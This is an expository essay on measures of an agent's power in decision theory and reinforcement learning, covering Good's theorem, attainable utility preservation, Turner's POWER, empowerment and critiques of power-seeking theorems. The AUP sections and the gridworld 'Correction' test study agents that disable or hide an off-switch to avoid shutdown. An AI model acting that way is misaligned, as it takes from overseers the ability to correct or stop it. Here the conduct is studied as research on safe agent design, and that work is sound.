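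In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the expected value of free information is never negative, a result now known as Good's theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as a neglected forerunner. Frank Ramsey had also proved the result in an unpublished note that later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

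The proof starts with an agent that commits to one act whatever the experiment shows. Averaged over the possible results, the act's expected utility is the same as it was before the experiment. An agent that picks the best act after each result does at least as well as it would by committing to any single act, including the one it would have chosen without seeing the result. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) contains the same argument in terms of optimal action values, the quantities that a reinforcement learning agent estimates.

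Decision analysts use a companion measure, the value of control, which is the gain from being able to set an uncertain quantity rather than only find out what it is. In a variation on the candy example, the agent can take the candy or open a door that hides either chocolate or a hug, with equal probability. Information lets the agent see what is behind the door before choosing, while control lets it decide what is there.

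| Candy, chocolate, hug | Choosing blind | Choosing after a look | Choosing what is there | Value of information | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.50, 0.52, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent opens the door whatever is behind it, so information is worth nothing to it, but control is worth a lot. The second agent opens the door only if it knows the chocolate is there, and otherwise takes the candy. The third always takes the candy, so neither information nor control helps it. Control is worth at least as much as information in every row, since the best case can't be worse than the average over cases.

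All these values are zero or positive because an agent with a free option can still do what it would have done without it. If it does that, the option is worth nothing. No agent loses under Tarsney's inclusion relation for the same reason. Tarsney treats free information as a case of inclusion, because an agent can take the same action whatever it learns.

Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, thinks this makes the point uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that Good's theorem is informative even though information is hardly ever free, and that idealised power may be useful in the same way. That seems right about the sign of the gain, but the theorem doesn't determine its size, since it holds equally for the agent that gains 0.25 and the one that gains nothing.

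The guarantee depends on several conditions, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Savage and Good assumed, for example, that the agent learns propositions for certain and adjusts its other beliefs by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities it previously held conditional on what it has learned. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to agents that update on uncertain information.

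The agent must also be able to ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that uses a range of probabilities and judges each plan by its lowest expected value over that range. If the agent must act on a signal, free information can make it worse off by this standard.

Other agents' reactions can also make a gain in power harmful. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a game in which the first player has an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. The second player can ignore what it saw, but the first player still knows that it was watching. The same could happen with other kinds of power. If people respond to an agent's new ability by becoming more hostile, the agent can't undo their response by leaving the ability unused.

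### Penalising changes in attainable value

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses single-goal gaps to make agents more cautious. Designers often specify the wrong reward function, and by the time they notice, the agent may have done something irreversible. A factory robot, for example, might break equipment that the designers need for their real goal. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a list of auxiliary goals alongside its main one and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. The list need not include the goal the designers should have specified.

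For an action a in state s, let Q_i(s, a) be the best value the agent could achieve for auxiliary goal i after taking that action, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

R is the main reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the experiments, Scale(s) is the sum of the auxiliary values Q_i(s, ∅) after doing nothing. Each term in the penalty is the absolute value of one goal's gain from power, where A is the position the action leads to and B is the position that follows from doing nothing.

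Suppose the auxiliary goals are the three in the table above, and a very patient agent gets the candy if it does nothing. Waiting for a choice between chocolate and the hug changes the three values by 0.7, 0.02 and −0.3. The penalty is 1.02, the scale is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.5, and the ratio is 0.68. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, waiting subtracts about 0.46 from the agent's main reward at that step.

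Dividing by the scale ensures that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same factor doesn't change the result. Adding a constant to the rewards still changes the result, because the constant increases the scale but not the penalty. To avoid that, the designer can divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. Neither choice determines how much weight each auxiliary goal should have relative to the others.

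### Why increases count

Turner and colleagues use shutdown to explain why an agent should be penalised even for becoming better able to pursue the right goal. An agent that would otherwise be switched off can keep its main reward by hiding or disabling the switch. Almost every auxiliary goal is easier to pursue for an agent that is still running, so a penalty only for decreases in the ability to pursue these goals would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, but a penalty for change in either direction does.

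The comparison also has to extend far enough into the future. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. At a discount rate of 0.996, disabling it immediately has a value of 250 for that goal. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the difference between staying on and being off is 250. Comparing what would happen if the agent did nothing for several steps after each choice fixes this problem.

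Turner and colleagues tested all this in five small gridworlds, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In each one it can do something harmful that its reward function ignores:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- Damage: bumping into a person.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward and then putting it back.
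- Interference: stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent earned 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers deducted 2 from its score, but the agent did not see this penalty. They drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, each giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned values for these goals over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. The full AUP agent also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead.

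| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Penalty for decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Comparison with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Comparison with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

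Removing only the absolute value (third row) makes the agent disable the off-switch, as predicted. The agent without a model looks only one step ahead and leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1. It then never finishes a task that ends the episode, because ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, and the resulting penalty of λ exceeds the reward of 1. The agent in the last row puts the vase back so that the world again matches what would have happened without the agent.

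In Options, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. If the gains and losses of different goals were unrelated, we would expect to need very many random goals before one happened to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues infer that optimal values are correlated across goals. This suggests that an action that greatly reduces the attainable value for one goal will often do the same for others. But the grids have only dozens of states, and when part of a grid becomes unreachable, attainable value falls for all goals that assign independent rewards to states.

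### A larger test

SafeLife, a harder test, is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Turner and colleagues rewarded the agent for creating or removing certain cells and measured how much it disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary goal. After 100,000 steps of random exploration, they trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward.

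The baseline was an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. On two of the four tasks, the AUP agent caused 28% and 39% as many side effects as the baseline and earned more reward. On the third it caused about 75% as many and earned a similar reward, and on the fourth it caused 63% as many but earned less. A simpler penalty for any departure from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP on some tasks, but the agent trained with it earned less reward, and usually none on the task where new cells appeared at random.

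The researchers tested agents on the levels they had trained on, so the results don't measure how well the method works on unfamiliar ones. They also couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, even though more goals had helped in the gridworlds.

In SafeLife the penalty is divided only by the number of auxiliary goals, with no scale term, so the right λ depends on the units of the auxiliary reward. The agent did well with λ at 0.1, but at settings above 0.5 it eventually stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during use, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

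### The average absolute gap

If a designer draws auxiliary goals from a distribution, the average penalty per goal, before weighting and scaling, estimates the mean absolute gap in attainable value between the two positions. Turner calls this the attainable utility distance and proves that it is never smaller than the absolute value of the mean gap. The two are equal when no goal loses attainable value, as with free options, or when no goal gains any. Otherwise the attainable utility distance is larger, because gains and losses partly cancel in the mean gap.

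In the original candy example, the mean gap is 1/6, which is the gains of 1/4 minus the losses of 1/12. The mean absolute gap adds the gains and losses instead, which gives 1/3.

A small sample of goals gives only a rough guarantee about this figure. Turner derives a bound on the sampling error. For rewards between 0 and 1, it implies that an estimate from 30 goals is within 0.25 of the true per-step value with about 95% confidence. Getting within 0.05 with the same confidence would take about 740 goals. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error will usually be smaller.

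Even an exact figure would not measure how much power the agent had gained. Suppose waiting led only to chocolate, with no option of a hug. The agent would then be swapping candy for chocolate, and the mean gap would be zero. But the mean absolute gap would still be 1/3, the average distance between two uniform draws. On average over these goals, the unscaled AUP penalty is as large for this swap as for giving up candy to choose between chocolate and a hug.

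## The average gain over many goals: average optimal value and POWER

If we average signed gaps instead of absolute ones, the candy-for-chocolate swap has an average gain of zero, as it should. POWER is based on this signed average.

### Average optimal value and its two corrections

Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of the paper he later published with Smith and colleagues, takes power to be the ability to achieve goals in general. To measure it at a state s, he draws a reward function R from a distribution, finds the optimal value of s for that goal, and averages over all the goals he might have drawn:

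V_avg(s) = average over R of V_R(s).

Here V_R(s) is the total discounted reward, not yet converted to a per-step figure. Someone who is about to enter an environment and doesn't yet know what their goal will be could use this average optimal value as a guide.

As a measure of power it has two defects. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner corrects both:

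POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) × (V_avg(s) − average reward of s).

The subtraction removes the present state's reward. The remaining rewards are weighted by γ for the next step, γ² for the step after, and so on, and these weights add up to γ/(1−γ). The factor in front divides by that sum, which turns the total into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that agents with different goals can obtain from the next step onwards. Turner and colleagues prove that it varies continuously with γ and has a limit as γ approaches 1, which gives the POWER of a very patient agent.

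If rewards are IID, the subtraction takes the same amount from every state, so POWER ranks states exactly as average optimal value does. With other distributions, the rankings can differ. Suppose state X always has a reward of 1 and leads to a dead end with a uniformly drawn reward, while state Y always has a reward of 0 and lets the agent choose between two such dead ends. At γ = 1/2, X has the higher average optimal value (1.5 against 0.67), but Y has more POWER (2/3 against 1/2).

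With IID rewards, the average gain per step also equals γ times the difference in POWER between two positions. "Wait" has a POWER of 2/3 and candy has 1/2, which gives the γ/6 calculated earlier.

The subtraction removes only the present step's reward. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER still mixes control with luck, because a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER even though the agent controls nothing. To measure control alone, we can also subtract the best average an agent could get by fixing its policy before learning its goal. The result is zero for the lucky state, and with IID rewards it equals POWER minus the average reward. When we measure the gain from a position, though, we should keep the luck, since an agent has a reason to go where the rewards are high whether or not we call that power.

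### What a lasting choice is worth

At a dead end, the agent receives one state's reward forever, so the state's POWER is 1/2 when rewards are uniform and IID. No state has lower POWER, and Turner proves that in a deterministic environment a state has POWER of exactly 1/2 only if the agent has no choices left. If the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, it can choose the higher of the two rewards, so its current state's POWER is 2/3.

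With n such options, POWER is n/(n+1), the average of the highest of n uniform draws. The highest draw is below x only if all n draws are, which has probability xⁿ, so it exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the integral of its probability of exceeding x, so the average highest draw is the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/(n+1). A quicker argument is that the n draws cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n+1 pieces with the same average length, and only one piece lies above the highest draw, so the highest draw is on average 1/(n+1) below 1.

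The formula requires options that last. Suppose the agent can move from a state to either of two others, but both of them send it straight back, so that it alternates for ever between a free choice and a forced return. The steps on which it chooses pay 2/3 on average and the forced returns pay 1/2. The choice comes first, so

POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

POWER is close to 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next step, and it falls to 7/12 for a very patient one. Patience reduces POWER here because a patient agent gives more weight to the forced returns. In one of Turner's examples, the agent chooses among two states, then among three, and then ends up in the same final state whatever it chose. At γ = 0.99, the starting state's POWER is 0.504, barely above that of a dead end.

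Turner also calculates what a delay costs. If the agent has to pass through ℓ forced steps before it reaches a state s′, then

POWER(start) = (1 − γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × POWER(s′).

Three lasting options after one forced step are therefore worth 1/2 + γ/4, while two options available immediately are worth 2/3. The three options are better only if γ is above 2/3.

All these figures depend on the reward distribution. Turner reports that when high rewards are rare, the three delayed options seem to become better at a lower discount rate. We can check this with a distribution in which a reward is below x with probability x^(1/10), so half of all rewards are below 0.001. The highest of n draws then averages n/(n+10), and the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.54.

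| Lasting options | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, scarce rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Going from 10 options to 100 adds 0.08 to POWER if rewards are uniform and 0.41 if they are scarce. If an agent must choose between a branch with 10 end states and a separate branch with 100, the larger branch is better for 91% of goals under either distribution. The gain from extra options depends mostly on how likely the first few are to include a good one.

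### Limits on the gap between two states

The swap argument gave no limit on the size of the gain, but Turner and colleagues prove two results about POWER that do. The first is that no state's POWER exceeds the highest reward in the environment, averaged over goals. A state reaches this limit if the agent can go from it to any state in one step and stay there.

With uniform IID rewards and N states, POWER is at least 1/2 and at most N/(N+1), so any two states differ in POWER by less than 1/2. Even in Turner's environment, where the agent has 10^53 options if it lives and one if it dies, survival adds less than 1/2 per step on average, because a dead end with a random reward has an average value of 1/2 per step. With the scarce rewards in the table, the difference could be as large as 0.91.

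The second result concerns moves that the agent can undo. If all rewards lie between b and c, and two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, then

|POWER(s) − POWER(s′)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

The proof resembles the one for single goals. An agent at s′, the state with less POWER, can go straight to s and receives at least b for that step, so

POWER(s′) ≥ (1−γ)b + γ × POWER(s).

Subtracting both sides from POWER(s) shows that the difference is at most (1−γ) × (POWER(s) − b), and POWER(s) can't be higher than c.

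If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. These figures look small partly because they are per-step averages, which spread a patient agent's one-time loss over a long future. In total reward, with IID rewards, the limit is γ(c − b), slightly less than the difference between the best and worst rewards for one step. An agent that can reverse a mistake in one step therefore loses at most about one step's worth of reward.

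Under uniform IID rewards we can halve the limit, since the step back to s gives a reward of 1/2 on average instead of the worst possible reward. If a room's only exit leads to a hub with very many lasting options, the room's POWER is about (1−γ)/2 below the hub's, which is close to this smaller limit. A patient agent therefore loses very little by being in the room, even though the room offers no choices and an observer might call the agent powerless.

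As with single goals, POWER can differ greatly between two states only if the way back is long or doesn't exist. If the return takes k steps, the difference is at most (c − b)(1 − γ^k). With rewards between 0 and 1 and a return of 100 steps, this limit is 0.63 at γ = 0.99, but only 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. If the agent can get from s′ to s but not from s to s′, POWER at s′ can't be far below POWER at s, but it can be far above it. For example, an agent at "wait" can still go to the chocolate but could never come back.

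The way back also has to be reliable. Suppose an attempt to return succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent permanently stuck in the worst state. For a very patient agent, the limit then rises from zero to a tenth of the range of rewards. If a failed attempt takes only one step and the agent can try again, the limit returns to zero. So to judge how strongly a patient agent would resist a loss of power on average, we need to know whether it could recover what it lost and how likely it is that recovery would fail permanently.

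### The share of goals times what they attain

POWER can also be broken down by outcome. Turner calls the part that comes from the goals for which an outcome is best that outcome's *contribution*:

contribution = share of goals that choose the outcome × average value those goals attain.

At the start of the candy example, each of the three treats is best for 1/3 of goals, and a very patient agent attains 3/4 on average across those goals. Each treat therefore contributes 1/4, and these add up to the start state's POWER of 3/4. Waiting leads to two of the treats, so it contributes 1/2, twice as much as candy.

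In the early version of the paper, Turner uses contributions to draw conclusions about shares. With uniform rewards, the goals that choose an outcome attain between 1/2, the average reward of a random state, and 1 on average. The ratio of two actions' shares is therefore at least half the ratio of their contributions, and vice versa. For example, if one action contributes 100 times as much as another, at least 50 times as many goals favour it. The factor of two comes from the uniform distribution and would be larger for scarce rewards.

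An outcome's contribution depends on both the share of goals that favour it and how much those goals attain. That amount includes what they could have attained without the outcome, so it isn't a measure of gain. The goals that favour waiting attain 3/4 on average and would have attained 3/8 on average from candy, so only half of waiting's contribution is a gain over candy. If all rewards lay between 0.50 and 0.51 instead, waiting would still contribute twice as much as candy, but the gain would be a hundredth as large.

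An action's contribution also differs from the POWER of the state it leads to. Candy contributes 1/4 to the start state, while the candy state has a POWER of 1/2, because POWER averages over all goals, not only those that would choose candy. An action that leads to a state with more POWER can still be optimal for fewer goals.

### Agents that don't know the best policy

POWER assumes that agents follow the best policy for their goal. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure anyone near a ticket shop has the power to win. Turner and colleagues think that this is wrong for agents of limited ability, so they define a suboptimal version that replaces the optimal policy with a function *pol*. This function takes a goal and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would actually follow. The agent's POWER is then the average value it attains, which may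 be well below the best possible value.

Their example has 10^(10^10) actions. At the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random soon learns how to reach three of the end states, but it has practically no chance of finding the single actions that lead to the other two.

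Turner and colleagues calculate the start state's POWER at three levels of competence. The same reasoning gives the figures for the two branches, with uniform rewards and a very patient agent.

| What the agent knows | Start | Left branch | Right branch | Gain from right over left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
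| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |

The environment is the same in every row. For an agent with full knowledge, the right branch offers more power by 1/12, but for an agent that lacks two facts, the left branch offers more by 1/6. An analyst who calculated ordinary POWER would get the direction and size of the difference wrong for the second agent. Competence at the start state also matters more than the choice of branch, since learning the common actions adds 1/4, which is more than any difference between the branches.

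Adding an option without removing any others can also make a suboptimal agent worse off, which can't happen to an optimal agent. For example, an agent that picks at random between two end states gets 1/2 on average. Adding a third end state that is worth 0 under every goal lowers this to 1/3, so the average gain from the extra option is negative.

This version of POWER requires a lot of information, because *pol* must specify what the agent would do with every goal in the distribution, including goals it has never had. Turner wrote in the early version that exact calculations are infeasible for non-trivial environments even with optimal policies, although researchers have computed POWER in small gridworlds.

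### Empowerment: control measured in bits

An older measure does without goals altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 under the name *empowerment*, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register at a later time. The idea comes from information theory. We treat the agent's action A as a message sent through the environment, and the later sensor state S′ as the message that arrives. If the agent picks its actions at random with some set of probabilities, the mutual information I(A; S′) is the average number of bits that S′ reveals about A. Empowerment is the highest value that any choice of probabilities can produce:

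empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′).

These probabilities serve only to score the state. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't use them to choose its actions.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as ranging from zero, when actions change nothing, to log₂ N bits, when the agent has perfect control over N distinguishable states. The paper calls empowerment "a measure of possibility, not actual reward". We can compare the two measures for a set of lasting options that the agent can reach in one step.

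| Lasting options | Empowerment | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.800 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.9990 |
| 2,048 | 11 bits | 0.9995 |

Each doubling of the options adds one bit of empowerment, but the first doubling adds 0.167 to POWER and the eleventh adds only 0.0005, so we can infer very little from a gain in bits about how much better off an agent would be. The two measures also differ when control is unreliable. Suppose the agent can choose between two lasting states but ends up in the wrong one 10% of the time. Its empowerment falls by nearly half, from 1 bit to 0.53, while its advantage in POWER over a dead end falls by only a fifth, from 0.167 to 0.133.

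Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment looks a fixed number of steps ahead, which the analyst has to choose, whereas POWER uses the agent's own discount rate. Looking ever further ahead doesn't solve this, because empowerment may never settle on a value. From the alternating state described earlier, the agent can be in either of two states after an odd number of steps, so empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it is always back where it began, so empowerment is 0 bits. The state's POWER has a limit of 7/12.

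Their second objection is that empowerment counts where the agent can be at a given time and ignores how its choices fit together. To illustrate this, suppose an agent passes through one of two rooms and then settles in one of two gardens. In one version, the agent chooses the room and the garden separately. In the other, the left room leads only to the left garden and the right room only to the right. In both versions the agent can reach two places after one step and two after any later number of steps, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But in the first version it can have both its favourite room and favourite garden, while in the second it may have to give one up. With uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, POWER is 0.667 in the first version and 0.617 in the second.

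They accept that empowerment could be adjusted, perhaps by measuring capacity between actions and whole trajectories instead of single future states. In the example, this gives 2 bits for the first version, which has four possible trajectories, and 1 bit for the second, which has two. They still think POWER suits Markov decision processes better because it builds on optimal value.

Empowerment researchers don't seem to have answered these examples directly, but some now use measures of the kind that Turner and colleagues suggest. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) mentions a generalisation to sequences of states, which it credits to Tiomkin and colleagues. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that covers the full trajectory and lets each action depend on everything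 that has happened so far. It reports the capacity in total bits over a window of time, to compare it with the log₂ N bits needed to single out one of N equally likely goals. The analyst still has to choose the window. Over T steps, the alternating agent scores about T/2 bits, because it makes a fresh choice on every second step.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* compares POWER and empowerment by what they require. POWER needs a distribution over rewards, and critics such as Thorstad and Tarsney say that much of what the theorems show comes from that distribution. Empowerment doesn't need one and doesn't confuse control with luck, but it can't express how much a person has lost, by their own values, when their control shrinks. It is limited in the same way as a measure of an agent's incentives, because whether a bit of control is worth a risk or a sacrifice depends on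 what the agent wants to do with it.

Empowerment also depends on assumptions about what matters. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment*, a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control, and a different sensor gives a different score. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* asks researchers to report the resolution of the measurement and hold it fixed when they compare systems. With a sensor that can distinguish a million shades of grey, an agent that controls a dimmer switch would have an empowerment of about 20 bits. POWER with IID rewards also overstates this agent's power, putting it at almost 1, because each shade gets its own independent reward. We can correct this in POWER by using a distribution in which similar shades have similar rewards, but in empowerment we can only choose a coarser sensor.

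## Cases in which the share and the size come apart

In the candy example, waiting has more POWER than candy and is also better for more goals. But the two measures can rank two positions differently, and one can change a lot while the other stays the same.

### Power as a detour

Suppose an agent has to choose between learning a trade and going to college. It can practise the trade forever, or leave it for college at any time. Once in college, it cannot return to the trade. It must enter either law or medicine and stay in that profession forever. All rewards are uniform and IID.

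A very patient agent in the trade can still end up in any of the three occupations, so the trade's POWER is 3/4. From college it can reach only two of them, so college's POWER is 2/3. But learning the trade is the right first move only for the 1/3 of goals that rank it above both law and medicine. For the other 2/3, the agent should go straight to college. Turner and colleagues report the same four figures for an example in an appendix to their paper, which they use to answer the suspicion that optimal policies tend to seek POWER by definition.

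The average favours the trade because the goals that lose by it lose so little. Let T be the reward for practising the trade and W the per-step value of being at college. If T is above W, the agent stays in the trade and is better off by T − W at every step, which adds up to (T − W)/(1−γ). If T is below W, an agent in the trade leaves for college at the next step. Its total is

T + γ × W/(1−γ),

compared with W/(1−γ) for an agent already at college. The difference is W − T, and the agent loses it only once. At a discount rate of 0.99, the figures are as follows.

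| Goals | Share | Average gain from being in the trade, total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Better served by the trade | 33.5% | +24.9 |
| Better served by college | 66.5% | −0.37 |
| All goals | 100% | +8.1 |

The average gain of 8.1, divided over all future steps, is 0.081 per step, close to the difference in POWER of 1/12. The median goal loses about 0.17. When more than half of goals gain from a position, the median gain is positive, but the mean gain, which POWER reflects, can have either sign.

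An onlooker who wants to predict the agent's first move should use the share and predict college. Someone who must pick a starting position before learning their goal should use the size and pick the trade, although once they learn the goal, they will probably find that college would have been slightly better.

### The correction behind the example

Turner did not separate the two measures at first. He took his early theorem linking contributions to shares as evidence that agents tend to head for powerful states. The researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the share of goals is a factor in an outcome's contribution, so anyone who applies the theorem must already know the share they want to find.

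Shah also suggested the story about college. In his version, a trade school leads to a third career, while the version above merges the school and the career into one state. Turner accepted that the story ruled out any theorem saying that agents seek whichever future states have the most power, because some powerful states are too far out of the way. The states that optimal policies tend to visit depend on where the agent starts.

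In a later version, Turner and colleagues define POWER-seeking actions and probably optimal actions separately, then prove that an action with strictly more options is both. The theorem requires that the states each action leads to be unreachable by any other route. The college example violates this condition because the agent can reach law and medicine whichever way it starts. When the actions share no destination, neither can be a detour to the same place, so the two measures agree on which action ranks higher, though not necessarily on anything else.

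### The same share at any size

Return to candy and waiting, and suppose that candy branches into n end states and waiting into 2n. For a very patient agent with IID rewards from any continuous distribution, the best end state is equally likely to be any of the 3n, so waiting is better for 2/3 of goals whatever n is. The average gain from waiting is

(average highest of 2n draws) − (average highest of n draws),

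and this depends on the distribution.

For uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the average highest draw is n/(n+1), as before. For exponential rewards with a mean of 1, where a reward exceeds x with probability e^(−x), it is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

To see why, imagine n light bulbs whose lifetimes are exponential with mean 1. While all n are burning, the average wait for a failure is 1/n. With n − 1 left it is 1/(n−1), and so on, until the last bulb burns for an average of 1 more. The last bulb's lifetime is the highest draw, and its average is the sum of these waits. Doubling n adds the terms from 1/(n+1) to 1/(2n), whose sum approaches ln 2, or about 0.693, as n grows.

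The third distribution is a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and minimum 1, where a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x². The highest of n draws averages 4ⁿ divided by the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n, or roughly √(πn). The table also includes standard normal rewards and the scarce rewards from the earlier table of lasting options, which lie between 0 and 1 but are mostly close to 0.

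| End states after candy and after waiting | Share favouring waiting | Uniform | Scarce | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 66.7% | 0.167 | 0.076 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 and 20 | 66.7% | 0.043 | 0.167 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.30 |
| 100 and 200 | 66.7% | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 7.34 |

With the share held at 2/3, the average gain can fall towards zero, level off, grow without limit, or rise and then fall.

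A rule of thumb explains most of this. The highest of n draws is usually near the value that one draw in n exceeds, so doubling the number of options raises the best one from about the one-in-n value to about the one-in-2n value. For uniform rewards, the best option rises from 1 − 1/n to 1 − 1/(2n), a gain of 1/(2n), which is tiny when n is large. For exponential rewards, it rises from ln n to ln n + ln 2, so every doubling adds the same amount. For the Pareto rewards, it rises from √n to √(2n), an increase of about 41%, so the absolute gain grows with each doubling.

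### Extreme value theory

The central result of extreme value theory, the statistics of highest and lowest draws, is that the highest of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, can converge to only three kinds of distribution. *Extremes and Records* (2019), a set of lecture notes, classifies them by the shape of the upper tail: tails that fall off exponentially or in a similar way (Gumbel), tails that follow a power law (Fréchet), and tails that stop at a maximum (Weibull). *Extreme fluctuations in noisy task-completion landscapes on scale-free networks* lists the exponential, Pareto and uniform distributions as respective examples.

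The type of limit doesn't fully determine how much doubling the number of options adds. Normal and exponential rewards both lead to the Gumbel limit, but the gain from doubling shrinks towards zero for normal rewards and levels off for exponential ones. The gain also levels off for gamma distributions, a family that includes the exponential. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) gives a formula for where the highest draw from a gamma distribution lies. Its main term is proportional to the logarithm of the number of draws, so each doubling adds a roughly constant amount.

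Power laws are more predictable. The average maximum of n draws from a Pareto tail with exponent α above 1 grows in proportion to n^(1/α), according to *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025), which uses these averages to calculate welfare gains. *Extreme bandits* (2026) bounds the error of this approximation for a broader class of distributions and shows that the error becomes negligible relative to the average.

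The growth rate can be explained by the fact that the highest of n draws exceeds x with probability at most n times the probability that a single draw does. *Fighting Bandits* uses this to derive an upper limit of α/(α−1) × n^(1/α) for a slightly shifted Pareto distribution, which is 2√n when α = 2. The same argument gives the same limit for the rewards in the table, not far above the true value of about 1.77√n.

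Numbers in the table can be compared only within a column, because the units of each distribution are arbitrary. The 0.67 for exponential rewards in the second row shows that those agents gain more than they did with 1 and 2 end states, but not that they care more about waiting than the agents with uniform rewards.

Turner and colleagues also define POWER only for bounded rewards. The normal, exponential and Pareto distributions are unbounded, so their columns show differences in average optimal value, calculated in the same way, rather than differences in POWER. The scarce rewards do fit the definition, and they show that a gain can grow with the number of options, at least at first, even when no reward exceeds 1. The gain peaks at about 0.17 with 7 end states after candy and 14 after waiting, when the larger branch has a good chance of including a high reward that the smaller one lacks.

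The Pareto averages need particular care because these rewards have infinite variance. A few goals with enormous rewards account for much of the average, so an estimate from a random sample of goals would depend heavily on whether the sample included one of them. With an exponent of 1 or less, the average would be infinite, but the share would still be 2/3.

The share stays so steady here only because the end states are interchangeable for a patient agent. In a less symmetric environment, Turner and colleagues find two actions that are each optimal for half of goals when rewards are uniform. If each reward instead has probability x² of being below x, one of the two actions is optimal for (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20 of goals, or 53.75% at γ = 1/2. So the reward distribution can also affect the share, though the effect is small in this example.

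### Dreamland

In all these calculations, each state has its own independent reward. Thorstad attacks the power-seeking theorems with a case in which this assumption seems absurd. He starts with an environment from Turner and colleagues, where an agent can shut down forever or enter one of two rooms. The room on the right has two connected states, and the agent can stay in either. The theorems imply that most goals favour that room over shutdown.

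Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland, in which each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available in either room, and the same theorems now imply that most goals favour Dreamland.

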